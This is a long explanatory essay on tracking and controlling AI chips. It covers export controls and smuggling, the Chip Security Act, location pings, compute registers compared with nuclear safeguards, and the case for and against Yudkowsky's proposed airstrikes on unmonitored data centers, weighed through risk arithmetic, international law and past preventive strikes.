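The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the results suggest how well controls work when people can make a lot of money by evading them. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *Several US Cybersecurity Companies Support a Bill Against AI Chip Smuggling* (2026, in Chinese), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. If all of that money went on servers at ordinary prices of $35,000 to $50,000 per GPU, the case would involve 50,000 to 70,000 chips. This single alleged scheme would then account for a bit under 1% of the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Huang counted.

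Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between ten thousand and several hundred thousand in 2024. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

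The main proposal in Congress for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. If it passes, Faisal writes, the Commerce Department, which handles export licenses, would have to make companies track where their most capable chips go after export, or monitor the inventory. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods the draft allows: facility inspections, a company statement, or a signal from the chip itself, known as a ping.

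A ping works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the answer. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive early. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometers away, unless the smuggler has extracted its secret key and left a copy in Singapore to answer for it. The method is too imprecise to show which side of a border a chip is on. It also fails if the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, because the agency then knows that something is wrong but not where to look.

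As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law, though it is close. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They were waiting for Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signaled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to get a similar export bill cut from that year's defense bill.

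Nvidia's public objection has been to hidden controls in its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that back doors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a way in. That is a sound reason to oppose a remote off switch, but a location check doesn't need one. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, attacked the tracking itself in March 2026 and called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also fear that American companies would lose exports. On feasibility, Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed with their own trade group. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, said that their reaction in technical talks was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. (The three security companies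 whose letter of support NBC reported in June are hardly neutral either, since they develop location technology.)

Nvidia has since begun tracking some of its GPUs voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from data the server reports and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs so far, under 2% of those Nvidia had shipped a year earlier. The company also still sends people to customers' sites to check that the hardware is there.

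The Commerce Department's new rules, from November 2026, mostly concern who may buy or use chips. Companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department thinks diversion is more likely. The rules also restrict remote use of chips in third countries. A sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face more paperwork.

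Even if Congress passes the Act, it would give Yudkowsky just a small part of what he asked for. It covers only exports, but most AI compute, including the largest clusters, ends up in the United States. It is also meant to keep chips away from China so that American companies stay ahead, while he wanted governments to stop treating AI as a contest between countries. The technology would still be useful for his purposes, because if Nvidia builds chips whose approximate location can be verified, a later agreement could require the same of chips in the United States.

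### Finding a cluster nobody declared

A state that suspects a secret cluster would probably look at electricity first. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts around the clock, as much as well over 100,000 households. It needs a substation or a power plant, as well as cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph all of these. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is the same size as the missing cluster in the example. Huawei was not trying to hide Horinger, though, and a government could put its cluster beside an aluminum smelter or inside a military base that already uses a lot of power.

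Smaller clusters are far harder to spot. A thousand H100s need 1.4 megawatts, less than many factories and hospitals use, so satellites won't pick them out. Scher and colleagues list other methods that depend less directly on size: supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Supply-chain records can help because a cluster needs switches, cables and spare parts as well as chips. Whistleblowers may be the most promising, since a serious project needs skilled engineers, any of whom might talk.

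A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site the host country never declared. It is the obvious way to follow up a tip, but governments are reluctant to request one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and no member state requested one in the first twenty-five years. If inspectors find nothing, the accusing state looks foolish and has revealed what its intelligence services got wrong.

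Searching can't prove that no secret cluster exists. Each search that finds nothing makes one less likely, and at some point a government has to decide that it has seen enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Earthquake sensors couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, rather than scientific results. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

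Gaps in the register are a serious problem for Yudkowsky because he believes that one sufficiently large hidden training run could kill everyone. An ordinary arms control agreement can survive a little cheating, since a few hidden warheads don't change the balance between two countries that each have thousands. His best reply would be that even an incomplete register makes a secret project slower, smaller and more expensive, and gives others more time to notice it. That would be useful, but much less so than knowing where all the GPUs are.

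Daley also draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to reassure one side makes the other more vulnerable. In a war, an enemy could use a complete list of a country's AI clusters to choose targets. This risk is especially great under a plan that includes airstrikes on data centers. A government that doubted the coalition's intentions would have good reason to leave some of its sites off the list.

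### The surveillance objection

Many people first react to "Track all GPUs sold" by saying it would take a worldwide surveillance state, and it would if governments had to know who owns every graphics card. They would hold files on hundreds of millions of private people and need the power to enter their homes when a card went missing. A government could easily use the same powers against its critics.

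Defenders of tracking reply that the world already does something similar with nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards in more than 180 countries. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the accounts, measure samples, and install cameras and seals. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry meets an inspector. AI chips would suit this approach fairly well because they are expensive, come from a few factories, and mostly go to companies that already keep an inventory. Inspecting an Amazon data center would not invade anyone's privacy if the inspector counted the chips and did not look at customers' data.

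Nuclear accounting is less reassuring on accuracy. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as about enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs, without its records clearly showing the loss. This is why the agency doesn't rely on records alone. The worst failure involved undeclared sites. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared facilities while it ran a secret weapons program, and the inspectors learned how advanced the program was only after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets the IAEA ask for more information and visit more places. Inspections thus became more reliable by becoming more intrusive, and critics of chip tracking expect the same to happen with chips.

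Nuclear safeguards are also easier to limit than a chip register, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes and the IAEA can keep ignoring small quantities. An agency enforcing a falling compute limit would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. A register of large data centers can stay about as unobtrusive as nuclear inspection for some years. After that, the agency would have to look inside ordinary businesses, and people who objected to a file on every graphics card would eventually have a reasonable argument.

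## How the threat of an airstrike was meant to work

A register of AI chips covers only the countries that admit inspectors. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the countries in it to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. He gave this a single sentence in TIME and did not explain what would lead to a strike. He explained much more on 31 March 2023, in a note answering readers who thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He described the plan again in a TED talk that April and in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three years later.

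### From the ban to the strike

The plan starts with a group of nuclear powers whose leaders believe that large training runs could kill their own people. These countries stop such runs at home and announce, well before any crisis, that they will not let anyone else do them. In the 2023 note, Yudkowsky put the United States, Britain and China in the coalition and left Russia outside it. If the allies learn that Russia is building a large cluster, they destroy it before it can do any harm. He wrote that they should do this even if Russia threatens to respond with nuclear weapons.

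In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), Yudkowsky described a plan he called his "best bad take". A coalition of countries would track GPU sales, monitor every data center, and risk a shooting conflict to destroy "an unmonitored datacenter in a non-signatory country".

In TIME, the trigger was a country outside the agreement "building a GPU cluster", so such a country could not safely own one. If the trigger is instead that the cluster is "unmonitored", a government can refuse to sign and still avoid a strike by letting inspectors in. Yudkowsky's 2026 summary of the policy also suggests this reading, since it would keep the specialized chips in a limited number of data centers and allow them to run only under international supervision. He never discussed the change and may not have meant one, but the later version requires less of the target country and so is more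 likely to work.

Yudkowsky's example in 2026 was North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he thinks diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and warn, "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons". If that failed, the coalition would strike the data center. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them", but he would accept the risk rather than let one country "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

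Only this last version includes diplomacy as a separate step, and in it Yudkowsky goes straight from failed diplomacy to the missile. Critics objected in 2023 that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other ways to apply pressure, such as sanctions or cutting off chip supplies. Article XII of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, his 2025 book with Soares, does put trade restrictions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council before force, except in emergencies.

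### Accepting retaliation but rejecting first use

Some readers understandably thought Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes, because his line about running "some risk of nuclear exchange" did not say who would start one. He clarified in the note that he meant the other country would. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and saw no reason to drop it just because governments were also forbidding "first use of GPU farms". In 2026 he called the taboo one of the great triumphs of the postwar era. He also pointed out that a conventional missile is enough to destroy a data center.

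Risking nuclear retaliation is different from using a nuclear weapon, because after a conventional strike the other government would still have to decide to launch. But the coalition would knowingly impose that risk on everyone within range, including people in countries that had no part in the decision. If North Korea retaliated, many of the dead would probably be in South Korea and Japan.

Rejecting first use of nuclear weapons also leaves open how the coalition would respond to a nuclear attack. Yudkowsky expects North Korea not to retaliate because doing so would end badly for it, and he is presumably counting at least partly on the coalition's own nuclear weapons. Conventional missiles would be enough to destroy the building, but the plan would still rely partly on nuclear deterrence to limit retaliation.

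### Comparing the risks

Whether a strike is worth the danger depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the project causes human extinction if nobody stops it, and q the chance that a strike prevents this. Let w be how much the strike raises the chance of nuclear war, and v the loss from such a war as a share of the loss from extinction.

If the coalition does nothing, the expected loss is p. If it strikes, the project still carries a risk of p(1 − q), and the strike adds an expected loss of w·v. Striking therefore gives the lower expected loss when

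p·q > w·v

(This counts the two disasters separately and ignores the small chance of both.)

If q = 0.5, w = 0.1 and v = 0.5, then w·v is 0.05 and the strike breaks even at p = 0.1. At p = 0.99, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of superhuman AI, p·q is 0.495, about ten times w·v, and the strike is easy to justify. At p = 0.2, p·q is 0.1, so the strike's expected benefit is still twice its expected harm. At p = 0.01, p·q is only 0.005, so the strike does ten times as much expected harm as good.

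So a person with these values of q, w and v can agree with Yudkowsky about the strike without sharing his near-certainty. Two people with the same p can also disagree completely about it, because the break-even point equals w·v divided by q. The table shows how much that point changes with q, w and v, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates.

| Case | q | w | v | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
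| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The project would probably survive a strike | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The target is likely to retaliate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Future generations count, and survivors rebuild | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| The target has a small arsenal and is likely to use it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Even Yudkowsky, who is almost sure that the project would kill everyone, should not strike it if the strike almost certainly won't stop it. If q is 0.05, p is 0.99 and the other values stay at their starting points, p·q is 0.0495, slightly less than the expected loss from war.

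The value of w depends on how the other side would respond, which nobody knows. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on why a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, considers China or Russia attacking an American project. An attacker might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war, since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. This is a reason to think w is well below 1, but a government planning an attack would also want to believe it.

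People rarely discuss v, although it can change the answer more than anything else. A war that killed half of humanity has a v of 0.5 if only people now alive count. Someone who also counts everyone who might be born later, and who expects the survivors to rebuild, might put v at 0.01 or lower, because extinction would prevent all those future lives. That person should accept a strike at a p of 0.2%. Many people would take this result as a reason to distrust the comparison, or at least to doubt that it can justify a government gambling with so many lives.

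The last row is roughly the North Korean case. If North Korea's retaliation killed 40 million people, v would be about 0.005 and the break-even p would be only 0.5%, even with a 50% chance of retaliation. Against Russia, which has thousands of warheads, v could be a hundred times higher. Yudkowsky made the strike far easier to defend when he changed his example from Russia to North Korea, but accepting a strike on North Korea doesn't commit a reader to accepting one on Russia.

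### The danger from one data center

Most arguments about p concern AI as a whole, but a coalition deciding whether to strike needs to estimate p for one building. The two can be very different. If a hundred projects go ahead over the coming decades, each with the same independent chance of causing extinction, that chance only has to be about 4.5% for the total risk to reach 99%. Somebody who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone could then put p at 0.045 for any single project. With the starting values, that is too low to justify a strike.

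Yudkowsky can fairly reply that in his plan the ban is already working, so the rogue cluster may be the only one, and that if the coalition tolerates it, other countries will build their own. On that view, p should include the danger from all the projects that would follow. But q must then be the chance that the strike saves the ban, which is harder than destroying a building. Without a ban in place, q is close to zero for any single strike because all the other data centers keep running.

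The coalition could also be mistaken about what it has found, since the same machines can either train models or run finished ones. If the intelligence has a 40% chance of being correct, and the project would have a 20% chance of causing extinction if it is, then p is 8%, and on the starting values the coalition should not strike. The United States and Britain had studied Iraq for years when they invaded it in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

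### Making the threat believable

Yudkowsky hoped that a clear threat would make the strike unnecessary. If it usually does, the threat can be worth making even where the strike is not worth carrying out. Let d be the chance that the threat deters the target, and assume that making it carries no risk of its own. The expected loss with a threat is then

(1 − d) × [p(1 − q) + w·v]

With d = 0.9 and the starting values for the rest, this is lower than p whenever p is above about 0.5%. A coalition that puts p at 1% would therefore want to threaten a strike. But if the threat failed, the coalition would do better to back down than to strike, and the target can work this out too. Nuclear strategists have long faced the same problem, since threats are hard to believe when carrying them out would hurt whoever made them.

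The threat from Yudkowsky's coalition is believable because its members really do think an AI catastrophe is likely. They would want to carry out the strike if the target defied them, and he wants them to tell the target so "sincerely". Leaders who announced the policy without much fear of AI therefore could not expect others to take it seriously.

Current governments have too little of that fear, or none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss the danger as science fiction. According to the same paper, it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless work by a nuclear-armed rival. The paper's counterexample is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a decisive shift in power. The paper suggests that a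 similar decision about AI is most likely if a rival's systems are visibly improving themselves at great speed. On Yudkowsky's account, it would probably be too late by then. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and that most sabotage between states has happened in wartime.

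Yudkowsky described his policy as a miracle and assumed that governments would have changed their minds first, so none of this refutes him. But it does mean that the threat can't be used early to make the world take AI seriously, because leaders have to take AI seriously before they can make the threat.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists other requirements for deterrence. The deterring side has to draw a red line that the target must cross to do the unwanted thing, explain beforehand where it is, and see when the target crosses it. The target has to believe that the other side can and will act. The threatened harm has to outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and the target's leaders have to care about both.

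Abecassis was testing a different proposal, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage destabilizing AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks's example of a red line is a project in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis objects that foreign governments could hardly detect this and might have no time to respond. He recommends an earlier red line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

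Yudkowsky's red line has the advantage that a country would cross it early, when it builds a large cluster. Construction takes months, and satellites can photograph the site long before anyone trains a dangerous model there. But he never said how large a cluster has to be before the coalition would strike. A country could add a few racks at a time, and no single addition would seem worth a war. The falling compute limit makes this problem worse. If training methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year and the permitted cluster size falls in step, the limit drops by almost two-thirds a year. A cluster that was legal when it opened could become a target three years later, even if its owner had added no chips.

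Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think critics ask for too much precision. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Some vagueness could help Yudkowsky's coalition too, because countries might stay well below an uncertain limit. But unlike attacks on a power grid, computers are something almost every country wants for ordinary purposes, and countries with good reasons to approach a limit need to know where it is.

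### Misread signals

Yudkowsky's main reason for spelling out the threat was to prevent a war by miscalculation. In the 2023 note he considered the worst case, in which Russia is firmly committed to nuclear retaliation and the allies have decided to strike anyway. If Russia thinks the allies will back down, it builds the cluster and both sides carry out their threats. He is surely right that the allies should announce their decision if they have made it, but that doesn't show that the decision is wise or that Russia would be the one to back down.

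An airstrike on a data center could be mistaken for part of a larger attack. To prevent such mistakes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other does. They mainly had cyberattacks in mind, and the danger is greater with missiles. Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a Russian officer watching one on radar would have minutes to judge whether its target was a data center or a command post. A declaration made years earlier and repeated on the day of the strike might help the officer judge correctly.

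Historical evidence only partly supports relying on plain words. Yudkowsky blames vague signals for both world wars. In 2026 he cited a view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read polite British warnings himself and took them as conciliatory. A commenter on LessWrong replied that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had persuaded himself that Britain was bluffing. The German embassy in London supplied translations from British newspapers that favored appeasement. If the commenter is right, clearer wording would not have helped much, because Britain had already publicly promised to support Poland and the people around Hitler passed on what fitted their own view.

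### A target that does not believe in the danger

For the threat to work, the target has to believe that the coalition fears AI, but it doesn't have to share that fear. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the allies should state the threat just as explicitly even if large clusters were harmless, because Russia would still need to predict what the allies would do.

In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider leaders who think AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They admit that such leaders might be reckless enough to try building it. But they argue that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all declared the project a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed "probably wouldn’t want to try their luck against that coalition".

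That is plausible for a small country facing all six, but less so when one of the six is the holdout, as Russia was in the 2023 example. A government that sees no danger in AI will also look for another explanation of the threat, and an obvious one is that the great powers want to keep a valuable technology to themselves. The coalition's best evidence against this would be to close its own clusters first, including military ones, at enormous expense.

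Critics in 2023 asked readers to imagine China giving the United States six months to ban AI research and threatening airstrikes on data centers in California. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more demands. It might also speed up its research and hide its data centers. The comparison isn't exact, since Yudkowsky's coalition would include more than one country and would demand only what it had already done itself, but a proud government could react the same way.

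A government threatened with an airstrike might also go ahead with its AI project anyway, because it would lose the project whether it gave it up or was attacked. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues made this point about MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a government that goes ahead has to protect the project against attack, which leaves less to spend on research. Losing a finished cluster also costs far more than never building one. Still, a leader who expects superintelligence to bring control of the world might well risk $7 billion, the cost of the hardware in the largest cluster of early 2025.

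The coalition could increase the harm a violator would face by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, while deterrence by denial only aims to make the project fail. Abecassis regards punishment as more dangerous because it makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. Yudkowsky's threat to strike one data center with conventional weapons is deterrence by denial, which makes it safer but probably weaker.

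### What international law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids members to attack, or threaten to attack, another state's territory or political independence, so the advance declaration at the center of the plan could itself be illegal. In 1996 the International Court of Justice took the view that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Whether the declaration is legal therefore depends on whether the strike would be.

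*Attacking Big Data* (2024), by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen for the Lieber Institute, lists three exceptions to international law's ban on using force. The affected state can consent, though a government that is hiding a cluster will not. The Security Council can also authorize force, and a state can defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

The Security Council offers the best legal route. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can find that something threatens the peace, order sanctions, and authorize military action if sanctions are inadequate. All UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions, so it could ban unmonitored clusters even in countries that had never signed an AI treaty. But a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain each have a veto. Members must abstain from some votes on disputes they are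 party to, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so Russia could veto a strike on its own data center. North Korea has no veto, so the Council could authorize the strike in Yudkowsky's 2026 example if none of the five vetoed it, but it could not realistically authorize the one in his 2023 example.

Without the Council's authorization, the coalition would have to claim self-defense. Article 51 protects that right "if an armed attack occurs", and the International Court has read those words narrowly, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*. Most lawyers nevertheless accept anticipatory self-defense, which means acting just before an attack. The classic standard comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. The need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice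 of means, and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in the TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order*. A strike on a half-built data center would not meet that standard, because the coalition would have plenty of time to deliberate.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, defends a looser test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike first if its adversary intends to attack, has the capability or will soon have it, and this is the last chance for an effective defense. He would also give states more leeway when their survival is at stake. The last-chance condition fits Yudkowsky's argument, in which waiting until a superhuman AI exists would be too late. The intent condition does not fit, because a government that builds a deadly AI by mistake has no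 plan to attack anybody and would die with everyone else. Corn and Jensen considered Chinese AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, though they were thinking of strategic competition, not extinction.

A few lawyers would allow preventive force against more distant threats, especially existential ones. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic wrote on the blog EJIL Talk that most of the profession regards this view as "legally untenable", Middle East Eye reported in 2025. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It is close to the minority view, since it relies on Article 51 for preemptive action against both parties and non-parties. Its signatories could accept that reading of Article 51 among themselves but could not impose it on a country that refused to sign.

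Governments also cannot easily create a new exception to the ban on force. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, concludes that states have not acquired a right to destroy other countries' programs for weapons of mass destruction. Most lawyers regard the ban as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by treaty, so an exception would need the support of nearly every country.

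Gill also describes cases where other states more or less tolerated force without a clear legal basis, such as the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. In his account, a negotiated settlement was almost out of reach each time, and the force went no further than the emergency required. A single conventional strike on a data center after diplomacy had failed might meet both conditions. Political reactions can also be milder than legal ones. Just Security recorded that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defense when it attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Many scholars thought the attack illegal.

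Covert sabotage would be easier to defend legally than an airstrike. Corn and Jensen argue that corrupting an adversary's training data would usually fall short of a use of force, and that a carefully designed operation might not break international law.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2026 that only "lawful force" can prevent extinction. He was using "lawful" in a broader sense than "permitted by the UN Charter", to mean force that comes from a known source, follows rules that people can learn, and spares anyone who obeys them. A declared policy of striking unmonitored clusters could fit that description and still be illegal under the Charter. It would also differ from the domestic laws he compares it to, because the country facing the strike would have had no say in the rule.

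He had conceded much of this in the 2023 note. He did not dispute that most international agreements, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. He called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to threaten to strike a country that had not signed, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

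## Whether strikes would stop a project and what they would set off

Several scholars who have studied Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor doubt that it worked, though it is the usual example of a successful preventive strike and Yudkowsky cited it as a precedent. There are few other cases to learn from. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks on nuclear facilities relatively rare, and no government is known to have bombed a data center to stop an AI training run.

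### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak (also spelled Osiraq), a 70-megawatt research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid lasted less than two minutes, and the reactor had not yet started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years.

The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), argues that the strike on Osiraq did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear program. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA thought it could make about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8, while even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Iraq would therefore have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, and would have had to do it without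 being noticed. French technicians were always on site, and international inspectors visited every few weeks. To divert enough plutonium, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have needed extra fuel from France, which could have stopped sending it.

What Iraq did after the strike counts even more against the claim that it succeeded. Saddam Hussein freed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and set him to work on a bomb. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be too high, since they seem to come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom a former weapons inspector later accused of exaggerating. While inspectors confirmed that the reactor was a ruin, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere.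 In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can create a false sense of security, and Iraq deliberately encouraged one.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the Israeli raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons program "that did not previously exist". A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter dates Hussein's order to build one to December 1979, well before the raid. But according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer thinks the earlier program was drifting and that political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best".

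Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who compared strikes on nuclear programs in several countries, separate what a strike destroys from its indirect effects, such as making foreign suppliers more careful. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, relies on both. He argues that the raid forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult, and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Reiter replies that Iraq kept buying such equipment, including centrifuge technology from West Germany. He adds that Iraq would not have had a working bomb by 1991 anyway, because its scientists had not solved other weapon design problems.

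Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, and inspectors then dismantled the secret program. Nobody can know how the program would have turned out otherwise, but Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that Iraq might have ended up with a bomb. The raid owes much of its reputation to an invasion that the Israeli planners could not have foreseen.

The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no sanctions on Israel. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back at the time.

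Reiter's argument about inspectors is also relevant to AI. The later version of Yudkowsky's plan lets a state keep its cluster if it admits inspectors, and the Osirak strike suggests that this version is better. A coalition that bombed a monitored site would lose its best view of the project, and the owner would have little reason to let anyone monitor the next one.

### Syria, 2007, and Iran, 2025

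On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence identified it as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action against either country.

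No public evidence shows that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor, and by 2011 the country was in a civil war. *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) describes the Syrian program as delayed but not eliminated, which seems to understate the strike's effect. Of the three cases, Syria best supports preventive strikes.

Israel had several advantages there. Most of the project was in one building, and Syria could hardly replace it without foreign help. Israel also did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, so the Syrian government could pretend it had nothing to avenge. Yudkowsky's coalition would lack that last advantage, because his plan relies on announcing the threat in advance. The target's leaders would have to give in or respond publicly.

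The strikes on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel bombed nuclear sites, air defenses, commanders and scientists for twelve days, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Fordow was inside a mountain. Reiter had written twenty years earlier that Iran, North Korea and Iraq had learned from Osirak to disperse and hide their facilities.

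Estimates of the delay range from a few months, in an early American intelligence assessment, to the one to two years the Pentagon later gave. Neither could account for Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The attackers destroyed a great deal of equipment but knew less than before about the uranium, which mattered most, because inspectors lost track of it during the war and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within two weeks of the American strikes.

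Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve days and then, after giving warning, at an American base in Qatar. The Security Council met but passed no resolution against the strikes. UN sanctions on Iran resumed in September 2025, formally because Iran had breached an earlier nuclear agreement. The ceasefire lasted about eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

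Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses the term "preventive war paradox" to describe how an attack can succeed militarily but leave the attacker less secure in the long run. Iraq fits this pattern well, Syria does not, and it is too early to say whether Iran will.

### One strike or many

In both Iraq and Iran, the first strike was not the last. This affects the comparison of risks in the previous section, which treated a strike as a single event. Suppose that each strike buys D years before the target has rebuilt, and that each carries a chance w of starting a nuclear war. Holding the project back for T years takes T/D strikes, and the chance of at least one nuclear war is

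1 − (1 − w)^(T/D)

Yudkowsky thinks safety research could well take at least thirty years. If T is thirty years and D is two, the coalition has to strike fifteen times. The total risk is then 14% if w is 1%, and 79% if w is 10%.

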